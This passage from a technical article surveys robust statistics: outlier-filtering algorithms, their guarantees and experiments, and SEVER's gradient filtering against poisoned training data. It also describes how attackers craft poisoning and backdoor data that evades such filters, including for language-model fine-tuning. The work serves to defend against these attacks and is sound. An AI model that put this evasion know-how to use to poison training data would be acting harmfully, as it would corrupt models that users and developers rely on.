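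Sampling directions at random doesn't help, because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the diagonal. When the data are projected onto it, the false cluster typically lands about 1 from the centre, in the middle of the honest points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that covers all directions with a grid, takes the median along each grid direction, and combines the results. Its error is of order ε, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. If that number were 2^d, it would have 3,011 digits for d = 10,000.

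### What efficient algorithms can reach

An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the dimension, the sample size and 1/ε. For Gaussian data with known covariance and Huber contamination, the efficient 2017 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues has an error of about 1.8ε, within a factor of √2 of the smallest error that can be guaranteed. It looks for false points in several perpendicular directions at once. A genuine point may lie far out in one direction by chance but rarely does so in many, so a joint test can be stricter than a test of one direction.

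In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) reduced the running time to nearly that of computing an ordinary average, using about d/ε² data points, or 100 million in the example. They also extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs. When data points are selected in a suitable way by their response, their inputs are nearly Gaussian with a mean proportional to the coefficients, so a robust estimate of that mean can be used to estimate the coefficients.

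Strong contamination is harder to handle because the adversary can also delete good data. Suppose the adversary picks a direction, takes the 1% of draws that lie lowest along it, and reflects them across the true mean. The mean moves by 0.053 in that direction. The squared distances from the true mean don't change, so the variance stays almost exactly 1 and the statistician can't detect the change by looking for unusual variance. The median along that direction moves by only 0.025, but the statistician doesn't know which direction to check. The asymmetry would be detectable in averages of products of three coordinates, but there are 10¹² of these when d = 10,000. An adversary who accepts a smaller shift can avoid detection by those averages too.

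Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, used this idea to prove a lower bound. They constructed distributions that are standard normal in every direction except one, and that match many moments of the standard normal even in that direction. High-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions that could be the exception, and a typical average over the data gives almost no information about which one it is. They proved that any statistical query algorithm with error below order ε√log(1/ε) needs resources that grow faster than any fixed power of d and 1/ε. The bound holds for total variation contamination, and therefore for strong contamination too. It does not hold for Huber's model, where false points that shift the mean also tend to raise the variance, and the adversary can't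 delete extreme genuine points to lower it again.

In practice this gap is modest. The factor √log(1/ε) is 2.1 at ε = 1% and 2.6 at 0.1%. The 2016 paper also gives an algorithm that closes the gap, with a running time of roughly d to the power √log(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent.

Not knowing the covariance makes the mean harder to estimate. If the honest data is known to have variance 1 in every direction, any excess is suspicious. If its variance is only known to be at most 1, it might be 0.5 in some direction, and a 1% cluster at a distance of 7 would then raise the total to about 1 and shift the mean by 0.07 without exceeding the bound. The 2023 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues notes that, under known lower bounds of this kind, getting the error below order √ε takes about d² samples when the covariance is unknown, even for Gaussian data. Slow methods need only about d. For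 d = 10,000, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, that is 100 million samples compared with 10,000.

To do better, an algorithm has to use higher moments and certify that they are not unusually large in any direction. Checking every direction separately would take too long. A sum-of-squares proof instead writes the gap between the bound and the moment as a sum of squared polynomials. Squares are never negative, so the bound holds in all directions at once, and a computer can search for such proofs efficiently. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) that every sub-Gaussian distribution has proofs of this kind, which many specialists had doubted. For sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance, this improved the best error guarantee of an efficient algorithm from √ε to ε^(1−1/t) for any fixed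 t. At ε = 1% and t = 4, with constants set to one, the error bound falls from 0.1 to 0.03. There is evidence that the number of samples must grow as d to a power proportional to t, so only small values of t are practical in high dimensions.

The result needs bounds on moments of every order. If only the first few moments are bounded and the covariance is unknown, Hopkins and Li give evidence that efficient algorithms may be unable to reduce the error below order √ε. They show that extending the current approach, which relies on certifying moments, would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether a large network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. An efficient algorithm that doesn't certify moments could still succeed. Statistical query bounds can't rule one out, because a known algorithm reaches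 the optimal rate with few queries, though it then takes exponential time to process the answers.

Other evidence for these gaps comes from low-degree polynomials, another restricted class of methods. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) describes a robust estimation task where this approach gives the wrong prediction, so a gap inferred from it may still close.

Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the statistician knows only that the covariance is bounded, efficient algorithms can achieve an error of the optimal order, σ√ε, with about d/ε points, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, d/ε is one million.

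## Filtering by variance: how outliers are found and removed

In 10,000 dimensions, the false cluster at (1, 1, …, 1) moved the mean by 1 and raised the variance along the diagonal to about 100. In general, a group of false points that moves the mean a long way also raises the variance in that direction, so an algorithm can detect the group even when no single point in it stands out.

### Why a moved mean shows up in the variance

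Suppose a share ε of the points is false and moves the mean by δ in some direction. Because the false points make up only a share ε of the data, they must lie δ/ε from the true mean along that direction, on average. Their squared distances then average at least (δ/ε)², so they add at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. With ε = 1%, a shift of 1 adds 100, a shift of 0.1 adds 1, and a shift of 0.01 adds only 0.01. Large shifts are therefore easy to detect, and very small ones are not.

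False points do little harm if they don't pull the mean in a common direction. Suppose the sample has 100 million points, and the million false ones lie at distance 100 in random directions. They look like honest points, and they mostly cancel out, moving the mean by only about 0.001. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm needs to catch only the "consequential outliers", which together have a large effect on the mean. High variance doesn't always mean harm. If half the false points lay at (1, 1, …, 1) and half at (−1, −1, …, −1), the variance along the diagonal would rise to about 101, but the mean would not change.

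### Stability and the certificate

This argument leaves out the honest points. An adversary who deletes some of them can move the mean, and can also lower the variance to make room for false points. The theory limits both effects by assuming that the honest points are stable. As Diakonikolas and Kane define it, a set of points with true mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if the points that remain after the removal of any ε-fraction meet two conditions in every direction v of length 1:

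- The average of v·(x − μ) lies between −δ and δ.
- The average of (v·(x − μ))² lies between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

Here v·(x − μ) is the position of the point x along v, measured from the true mean μ. The definition is meant for honest data with variance 1 in every direction. If the covariance is different but known, a statistician can rescale the data first.

For a very large normal sample and ε = 1%, removing the top 1% of points along v moves the mean by 0.027, the most that removing 1% of the points can move it. Removing the 1% of points furthest from the centre, counting both sides together, changes the variance most, lowering it to about 0.925. Both conditions hold with δ = 0.0275.

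Smaller samples are less stable because honest points scatter by chance. With n points from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is about (1 + √(d/n))² even without contamination. For d = 10,000, that is 4 with 10,000 points, 1.21 with a million and 1.02 with 100 million. As a rule, n must be large enough that the sampling error √(d/n) is no bigger than δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the sample sizes that Diakonikolas and Kane list:

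| Honest data | δ, up to constants | Points needed | d = 10,000, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Four bounded moments, variance 1 in every direction | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 10 million |
| Bounded covariance only | √ε | d/ε | 1 million |

When the original points form a stable set, a small top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix certifies that the average is accurate. Suppose an adversary replaces an ε-fraction of a stable set. If no eigenvalue of the resulting covariance matrix exceeds 1 + λ, then the average of all the points is within a constant times (δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean.

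The proof compares the surviving honest points, G, with the false points, B. Let D be the distance between the means of the two groups, and let v be the direction from one mean to the other. The variance of the whole dataset along v is

(1 − ε) · Var(G) + ε · Var(B) + ε(1 − ε) · D²

By assumption, this total is at most 1 + λ. Var(B) can't be negative, and stability keeps Var(G) above roughly 1 − δ²/ε, so the last term is at most about λ + δ²/ε. D is therefore at most of order √(λ/ε) + δ/ε. Stability also keeps the mean of G within δ of the true mean, and the false points shift the overall average from the mean of G by εD. The total error is at most δ + εD, which is of order δ + √(ελ).

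With ε = 1%, δ = 0.0275 and λ = 0, the same steps with exact constants show that the error is at most 0.057. This is nearly the best possible bound, because the reflection attack from the previous section moves the mean by 0.053 without raising the variance. For the cluster at (1, 1, …, 1), where the top eigenvalue is about 100, the bound is 1.03 and the actual error is 1.

### The filter step by step

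If the top eigenvalue is small, the average is already accurate. If it is large, the top eigenvector gives a direction in which false points lie unusually far out. The randomized filter that Diakonikolas and Kane describe repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold 1 + λ, stop and return the mean.
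3. Give each point a score, its squared distance from the mean along v. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring ε-fraction and set all the others to zero.
4. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.
5. Return to step 1 with the remaining points.

If a million of 100 million points lie at (1, 1, …, 1), the average is at distance 1 from the true mean, and the top eigenvector points almost exactly along the diagonal. Each false point lies 99 from the average in that direction and scores 99² = 9,801, while genuine points score about 2 on average. The false points are therefore the highest-scoring 1%. Because they all have essentially the top score, the filter removes nearly all of them in one round, and the variance along the diagonal returns to about 1.

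Step 3 matters when the excess variance is smaller. Suppose the variance along v is 1.7. The honest points then have a total score of about n and the false ones about 0.7n, so removing points in proportion to their raw scores would remove more honest points than false ones. But most of the honest total comes from many small scores. The highest-scoring 1% of honest points add up to only about 0.085n, so once the filter sets the low scores to zero, nearly all of the remaining total comes from false points. Because the probability of removal is proportional to the score, the filter then removes more false points than honest ones on average.

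This advantage disappears as the excess shrinks towards 0.085, so the threshold can't be too close to 1. Diakonikolas and Kane's proof uses an excess of 8δ²/ε, about 0.6 in the example.

Because the removals are random, a round can remove more honest points than false ones. To bound the damage, Diakonikolas and Kane track the number of missing honest points plus the number of remaining false points. When ε = 1%, this count starts at no more than 2% of the sample, because the adversary has deleted 1% and added 1%. The count can't fall below zero and no round increases it on average, so it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever tripling. It therefore never exceeds 6% with probability at least 2/3. If the filter decides on each point independently, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with εn. Each round removes at least the highest-scoring point, so the process must end.

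### An attack that passes

An adversary who knows the threshold can stay below it. Suppose the filter removes points only when the variance in some direction exceeds 1.6. The adversary draws each false point from the honest distribution and then moves it by 7.7 along the diagonal, which adds 0.077 to each coordinate. The variance along the diagonal rises to 1.59, so the filter removes nothing. But the mean moves by only 0.077, compared with 1 for the cruder cluster. With a threshold of 1.1, the adversary could move the points by about 3.1 and the mean by 0.031.

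Spreading the false points over many directions doesn't help the adversary. If they form k equal groups in k perpendicular directions, each group can lie √k times as far out as a single group could before the variance in its direction reaches the threshold. Each group has only 1/k of the false points, so it moves the mean 1/√k as far as the single group would, and the k perpendicular shifts combine into a shift of the same size as the single group's.

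The constants are worse if the only assumption is a covariance bound. In this case, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2017) stops the filter when the top eigenvalue is at most 9 (with σ = 1). If the honest points barely vary in some direction, false points making up 1% of the data could lie about 30 away from them without being filtered out. They would move the mean by 0.3, which is three times the √ε in the rate.

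### Other ways to remove points

When the honest data are known to be normal, the filter can be deterministic. Only about one in 16,000 draws from a standard normal distribution lies more than 4 from the centre. If one point in 200 lies that far out along v, about 99% of those points are false, and the algorithm can remove them all. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that whenever the variance is too large, there is a cut-off beyond which at least two thirds of the points are false. If there were no such cut-off, the tails would be too thin to produce the excess variance. This deterministic filter requires the honest data to satisfy a tail condition as well as stability. With only a covariance bound, honest points may also lie far out, and a fixed cut-off might remove too many of them.

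The algorithm can draw one random number between zero and the highest score and remove every point that scores above it, or it can make a separate random decision for each point. It can also avoid randomness by reducing each point's weight in proportion to its score, but it may then need as many as εn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that on real data the algorithm usually finishes in a few rounds with the single random cut-off.

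Convex programming is an alternative to filtering. It searches for weights on the points, none larger than 1/((1 − ε)n), such that the weighted covariance has no large eigenvalue. Equal weights on the surviving honest points satisfy this, so a solution exists, and the certificate applies to any solution. However, the condition isn't convex, because changing the weights also moves the mean from which the variance is measured.

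To get around this, the algorithm takes a failed set of weights, fixes the weighted mean, and measures the spread around that mean along the top eigenvector of the weighted covariance. With the mean fixed, the spread is a linear function of the weights. Diakonikolas and Kane show that it is larger for the failed weights than for the solution, which puts equal weight on the honest points. A flat boundary therefore separates the two. The ellipsoid algorithm, a general method for convex problems, uses such boundaries to narrow the search until it finds acceptable weights. This takes polynomial time but is slow in practice.

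### The experiments of 2017

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested the filter on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. To test mean estimation, they set ε = 10% and used 100 to 400 dimensions with 1,000 points per dimension. The honest points came from a normal distribution with mean (1, 1, …, 1) and variance 1. Half the false points had each coordinate set to 0 or 1 at random. The other half were zero except in the first coordinate, which was 0 or 12, and the second, which was −2 or 0. These distributions imply that the plain average should be off by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

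The comparison included the plain average, distance pruning, the geometric median, RANSAC (which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best fit) and the 2016 method of Lai and colleagues. That last method first removes extreme points. It then accepts the average in the half of the directions with the least variance, and repeats the process in the other half. The errors of the first four methods grew with the dimension. The method of Lai and colleagues did much better, and the filter did best, with almost the same error as averaging only the uncorrupted points.

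The covariance tests used an ε of 5% and dimensions from 10 to 100. The filter works as before, but uses fourth moments to detect damage to the variances. In one test all the false points were at zero, the centre of the clean data, so a search for distant points would miss them. In high dimensions the filter's error exceeded that of the clean data by about 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues.

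These results depend on the kind of noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues looked for false points that were hard to spot and hard for the tested algorithms to handle, but didn't test an adversary who tailors the corruption to the filter. At ε = 10%, the reflection attack would move the mean by 0.35 without raising the variance. The filter also needed tuning, because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The tuned version adjusts its cut-off until it discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points, which requires a rough estimate of ε.

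Another test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In 2008, Novembre and colleagues showed that projecting such data onto the two directions of largest variance produces a rough map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added false points, which destroyed the map. Pruning didn't restore it, but the filter mostly did. The filter also removed some genuine points, particularly those for people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and an algorithm that searches for small groups far from the rest can't distinguish genuine groups from false ones.

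### Faster versions

One round of filtering takes roughly nd operations, because a computer can find the top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the data, without writing out the covariance matrix. But an adversary can place outliers in d perpendicular directions so that the filter must deal with one direction per round, which takes up to nd² operations in total. For 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions, that is 10¹⁶ operations instead of 10¹². A competing algorithm took about nd/ε⁶ operations, but at ε = 1% the factor 1/ε⁶ is 10¹².

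*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) reduced the running time to nd, up to logarithmic factors. A point's score is a weighted sum of its squared distances from the mean along all the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvector's weight is proportional to e^(α·variance), where α is a parameter. With α = 1, a direction with variance 5 has 7.4 times the weight of one with variance 3. If α is 0, the score depends only on the point's distance from the mean, as in pruning. If α is very large, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the ordinary filter. Values in between can catch outliers in many directions in the same round. The method approximates the scores quickly using random projections. Dong and colleagues ran a version for outlier detection on data with 8,192 dimensions. *Robust Gaussian Covariance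 Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020) applied the same scoring to covariances.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) uses ordinary gradient descent to choose the points' weights, with the top eigenvalue as the loss. The paper proves that gradient descent can't get stuck at a bad solution, even though the loss isn't convex. Wherever no small change in the weights would noticeably lower the loss, the weighted mean is close to the best achievable. But the better of the paper's two bounds on the number of steps grows as nd³/ε, or 10²² steps for 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions at ε = 1%. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) studies the related problem of honest data with rare extreme values. Its bound for gradient descent is of order nd² steps, while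 entropy scoring needs only a logarithmic number.

### Filtering a stream of data

All these methods keep the whole dataset in memory. At four bytes per number, 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions take 4 terabytes. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that reads each point once and uses memory proportional to the dimension d, up to logarithmic factors.

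The algorithm stores the filters instead of the points. A simple filter is a direction and a cut-off, which together take d + 1 numbers to store. When a new point arrives, the algorithm runs it through the filters it already has, and it uses the points that pass to build the next filter. This saves memory only if there are few filters, since storing d of them would take about d² numbers. The algorithm therefore uses a version of filtering that finishes in a logarithmic number of rounds.

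The algorithm needs a larger sample, about d²/ε points under a covariance bound and d²/ε² for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance. When d = 10,000, that is 10,000 times as many points as before. The proof also assumes that the points are independent draws from one fixed, corrupted distribution, so it doesn't cover an adversary who changes tactics partway through the stream. For normal data under Huber contamination, the 2023 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues also has a streaming version, which needs memory of about d plus a power of 1/ε.

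### Results from 2026

Fast algorithms now exist for regression under strong contamination too. For normally distributed inputs, a known polynomial-time method needed about d²/ε² examples, while d/ε² are enough if computing time is unlimited. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs in nearly linear time if the variance of the inputs doesn't differ too much between directions.

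For mean estimation, *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) removes the need to know how heavy the tails of the uncorrupted data are. It analyzes four methods that adjust the points' weights step by step, using one top eigenvector per step. These methods reach the optimal rate for any number of bounded moments from two upwards, as long as the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise the error can have an extra term of order σ√ε.

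They also replace the dimension d in the sampling error with the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances in all directions divided by the largest variance. If 100 of 10,000 coordinates have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001, the effective rank is only about 110. The method by Dong and colleagues is still the fastest when only the variance is bounded, but it doesn't reach the better rates that higher moments allow.

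The proofs by Oliveira and colleagues require the share of discarded weight to be slightly above ε and below one third. In simulations, they drew 500 points in 5 or 10 dimensions and replaced a randomly chosen share ε of them with a point at distance 3 from the mean. All four methods came close to the average of the unreplaced points up to ε = 30% and failed between 30% and 40%. At 45% and above, the weighted data had a smaller top eigenvalue than the clean data, but their mean was far off.

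The limit is one third false points, because above that share an algorithm that discards as many points as there are false ones can leave a false majority. If 40 of 100 points are false, for example, the algorithm may discard 40 genuine points, leaving 20 genuine and 40 false. False points packed tightly together have a small variance, so the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix can be low even when they are the majority.

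## SEVER: filtering gradients to protect a trained model

The filter protects an average, but a developer who trains on user data needs to protect all of a model's weights. The easiest precaution is data sanitization, or deleting odd-looking examples before training. It stops careless attacks but can fail badly against coordinated ones.

### Why screening the examples fails

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five ways of screening a classifier's training data. Three measured how far an example lies from its class average, its nearest neighbours, or the low-dimensional space that holds most of the data. A fourth measured an example's position only along the line between the two class averages, and the fifth used its loss under a model trained on all the data. The defender discarded the worst-scoring 5% of each class.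 Adding 3% poisoned data still raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

The attacks worked because the false examples were coordinated. A screen that looks for points without close neighbours can catch a single false example far from the rest, but it can miss a tight group whose members are close to each other. Screens based on the class average are harder to fool, so the false examples have to stay inside the accepted range and all push the model in the same direction. Loss is unreliable because the model used to compute it has already been trained on the false examples and may fit them well. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data and the test set. Older attacks, designed without any defence in mind, failed against the same screens.

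Several of these scores can fail at once, as a regression example shows. Suppose there are 9,000 honest examples with 81 inputs each. Every input is +1 or −1 at random, and the response equals the first input, so the correct weights are 1 for the first input and 0 for the others. A saboteur adds 1,000 identical examples whose first input is 9, whose other inputs are 0, and whose response is −1. Multiplying the first input by the response gives +1 for each honest example and −9 for each false one. The totals, 9,000 and −9,000, cancel, so least squares sets every weight to about zero.

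The model now predicts 0 for every input. Every prediction is off by 1, so honest and false examples have the same loss. The false examples lie 8.1 from the average input, slightly closer than the honest ones, which lie about 9 away. Each false example's nearest neighbour is at distance zero.

### Robust estimates at every step

Robust gradient descent works on gradients instead of inputs, and puts a robust estimate of their mean into every update.

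*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* shows that the remaining errors need not add up if the average honest loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Suppose the loss is quadratic with a curvature of 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and each gradient estimate is off by at most 0.1. Each step multiplies the distance to the best weights by 0.95 and adds at most 0.01, so the distance settles at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 or less. If the loss were flat in some direction, the steps would not shrink the distance in that direction, and 1,000 such errors could add up to 10. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) proves that robust gradient estimates are sufficient for robust regression, but adds that the resulting error may not be the smallest possible.

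The main drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch at each step, perhaps 100 examples out of a million. A filter that checks the whole dataset needs all million gradients, 10,000 times as many. It also keeps no record of which examples it removed in earlier steps.

### SEVER step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, avoid most of this cost by training first and filtering afterwards. Their algorithm works as follows:

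1. Train the model on the current examples with any standard method, until their average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the learned weights.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix G with n rows and d columns.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of G. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most, and it equals the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
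5. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
6. If the scores are small enough for the assumed covariance bound σ², stop and return the weights. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, and remove every example that reaches it.
7. Return to step 1 with the remaining examples.

When the model is an estimate w of a mean and the loss on a point x is half the squared distance from w to x, the gradient is w − x. Training then amounts to averaging the points, and SEVER becomes the ordinary filter.

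In the regression example, the gradient of half the squared error is x(w·x − y), which equals −yx when the weights w are zero. Every gradient has length 9, so removing the longest ones would not help. But the honest gradients have −1 in the first coordinate and a random +1 or −1 in each of the others, while the false gradients all have 9 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The variance is therefore 9 along the first coordinate and 0.9 along each of the others, so SEVER picks the first coordinate as v. It gives the honest examples a score of 1 and the false ones 81. With probability 80/81, the random cut-off falls between these scores and removes exactly the false examples, and retraining then recovers the correct weights. Otherwise, the cut-off falls below 1 and removes every example.

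SEVER typically needs only a few rounds, and each round can use software built for the particular learning problem. Filtering at every training step is slower but needs a weaker assumption about the data, because the set of well-behaved, uncorrupted examples can change from step to step. SEVER's proof needs a single set that behaves well at all the weights considered.

### What the theorem guarantees

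Let f̄(w) be the average loss of weights w over the whole distribution of honest examples, and ∇f̄(w) its gradient. The theorem in Diakonikolas and colleagues allows strong contamination. It assumes that at least a share 1 − ε of the examples form a good set that meets two conditions at every w the learner is allowed to choose:

- The covariance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
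- The average of their gradients is within σ√ε of ∇f̄(w).

With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns a critical point of f̄ up to an error of

γ + O(σ√ε)

This means that no small move within the allowed weights lowers the honest loss at a rate above this bound. Here γ is the learner's tolerance, not the step size. It limits how far from a critical point the learner may stop on the data it receives. The O hides a constant that does not depend on the dimension.

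When SEVER stops, the gradients of the remaining examples have small variance. As in robust mean estimation, this guarantees that their average is close to ∇f̄(w). Training has already brought that average close to zero, so ∇f̄(w) must also be close to zero.

If f̄ is convex, a critical point is a global minimum, so the theorem bounds the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of the best allowed weights. The bound is of order (σ√ε + γ)r, where r is the largest allowed distance of the weights from the origin. With σ = 1, ε = 1%, r = 10, γ = 0 and constants set to one, the bound is 1. If f̄ is also strongly convex with curvature ξ = 0.5, the bound falls to εσ²/ξ = 0.02, and the weights lie within σ√ε/ξ = 0.2 of the best ones. For support vector machines and logistic regression, two standard kinds of linear classifier, the bound is of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 at ε = 1%, and halving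 it would require 16 times less contamination.

Even for a simple model, a single σ may not work for all weights. In linear regression, the gradients and their variance grow as the weights move away from the correct ones. When the loss is strongly convex, Diakonikolas and colleagues handle this by running SEVER repeatedly, each time searching a smaller region around the last answer.

The theorem still holds for a neural network, whose loss is not convex, but it guarantees much less because a critical point can be a poor solution. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b has a zero gradient at a = b = 0 for any data, although it has learned nothing. The theorem also doesn't limit the distance between the weights SEVER returns and those that honest data alone would have produced. Two networks with equally low loss on honest data can behave differently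 on inputs that honest users rarely send, and backdoors exploit this.

### Spam filters and drug data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on linear models, using attacks that added false examples but did not remove honest ones. They compared it with training on all the data, with four rules that discard examples by distance, loss or gradient length, and with RANSAC. In the experiments, SEVER removed a fixed share of the examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, instead of using a stopping threshold. They set that share from the true value of ε.

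The drug data had 3,084 training examples and 410 dimensions. As in the regression example above, the attack pulled the weights towards zero, with the false examples adjusted to defeat the competing methods. At 10% contamination, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. Most of the competing methods did worse than no defence because they removed mainly genuine examples, which gave the false ones more influence. SEVER's error also stayed fairly small when Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against it.

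The spam data came from Enron and had 4,137 training emails and 5,116 dimensions. The false emails were generated using attack methods from Koh and colleagues. Error on uncorrupted data was 3%. At 1% contamination, the most damaging attack raised it to 7.3% with SEVER and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defenses. At 3% contamination, SEVER's error stayed below about 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5% in the worst case.

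In the six attacks that did better, SEVER could not detect some of the false emails until it had removed others. A support vector machine has zero loss, and therefore a zero gradient, on any email it classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Suppose two groups of false emails both train the classifier to treat the word "invoice" as a sign of spam. If the attack succeeds, the classifier may fit one group perfectly, so that only the other has large gradients. Once SEVER removes the group with large gradients and retrains, the classifier partly unlearns the false rule and misclassifies the remaining group, whose gradients become large. With three rounds instead of two, the error was at most 7.4% in all six attacks.

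These results are better than the theory guarantees. For the spam classifier, the theorem requires on the order of d/ε emails, which is more than 500,000 at ε = 1%, even without logarithmic factors. For linear regression, it requires d⁵/ε² examples, about 10¹⁵ for the drug data, ignoring constants. SEVER may well work with far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The experimenters also had information that an operator may lack, since they knew ε and used clean data to choose a setting of the learner.

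Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They attacked linear regression and small neural networks with poisoned data that gave up some damage to be harder to detect. The attacker knew the training data but not the defence. In most cases, SEVER and two similar defences worked well at low contamination and worse at high contamination. When the attack prioritised stealth, most of the defences they tested made the model less accurate than it would have been with no defence. The networks were harder to protect than the linear models.

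Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poisoned data shifts the model so far that the clean examples have the larger errors and gradients, and the filter then removes them instead of the poisoned ones. They also object that defences of this kind require the operator to know the contamination fraction in advance. An operator who sets it too high discards clean data, and one who sets it too low may leave poisoned examples in place.

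### The gradient matrix of a language model

Each gradient of a model with 7 billion weights contains 7 billion numbers, which take up 28 gigabytes at four bytes each. For 100,000 examples, the matrix G would take up 2.8 petabytes. Ordinary training doesn't need to store this matrix because it uses only the sum of the gradients. SEVER could recompute the gradients instead of storing them, but it finds the top singular vector by repeated multiplication, and each multiplication would then require another pass through the data. It also has to retrain the model after each round of removals. That would be hard to fit into Composer's five-hour cycle.

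One remedy is to train fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 4, this leaves 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. SEVER then needs only the gradients with respect to those numbers, and its theorem applies with the smaller d. An operator who updates all the weights, as Cursor does, can't use this remedy.

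Another remedy is to compress the gradients. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) filter the gradients at every training step, after multiplying each one by a random matrix that reduces it to a short sketch. The sketch approximately preserves the gradient's component along the top direction. With their settings, a gradient with 7 billion coordinates shrinks to about 2,300 numbers, so the sketches of 100,000 examples would take less than a gigabyte. The computer still has to calculate each full gradient once.

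Sketching can also hide an attack. Suppose the honest gradients have 10,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. By the same formula, the sketch has 921 numbers. Compressing the honest gradients this much raises their variance to about 11 in a typical direction and 18 in the direction where it is largest. False gradients that raise the variance in one direction from 1 to 5 would stand out in the full data but not in the sketch. This matters less if most of the honest variation lies in a few directions.

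Lee and colleagues prove an error bound that doesn't grow with the dimension but is very loose. At ε = 5%, it allows an error of 188 times the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients, whereas the optimal rate √ε is about 0.22.

Their experiments gave better results than that. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million weights, to classify the sentiment of sentences, using gradients from 20 participants. When 20% of the participants sent false gradients designed to defeat robust filters, accuracy fell to 45% without a defence but stayed at 93% with the sketched filter. An earlier version of the filter, which saves memory by cutting each gradient into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filtering each chunk separately, reached only 44%. Chunking brings back the problem of the coordinate-wise median, because an attacker can introduce a small error into every chunk.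 BERT's gradient has about 134,000 chunks, so equal errors in all of them combine into a total error about 366 times as large as the error in one chunk.

These attackers sent gradients directly, which a chat user can't do. Lee and colleagues also stopped two attacks that supplied only training examples, but they tested these on a small image dataset. They warn that some attacks may succeed without biasing any single step very much, and limiting the error of any one average doesn't rule this out.

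The closest test on a larger model is *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which screened the fine-tuning data of Llama-2-7B, a language model released in 2023. To reduce computation, the method uses only the gradient of the output layer, and only an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns. It scores each example by how evenly the 16 largest singular values of this matrix are spread, which takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At 10% contamination, the method found every poisoned example in the reported tests, but on one set of questions nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

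Unlike SEVER, GradSentry scores each example separately and doesn't look for a direction that the false examples share. It relies on the observation that examples carrying a backdoor tend to have more evenly spread gradients, and it has no bound like SEVER's on the damage from arbitrary false data. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of SEVER on a large language model.

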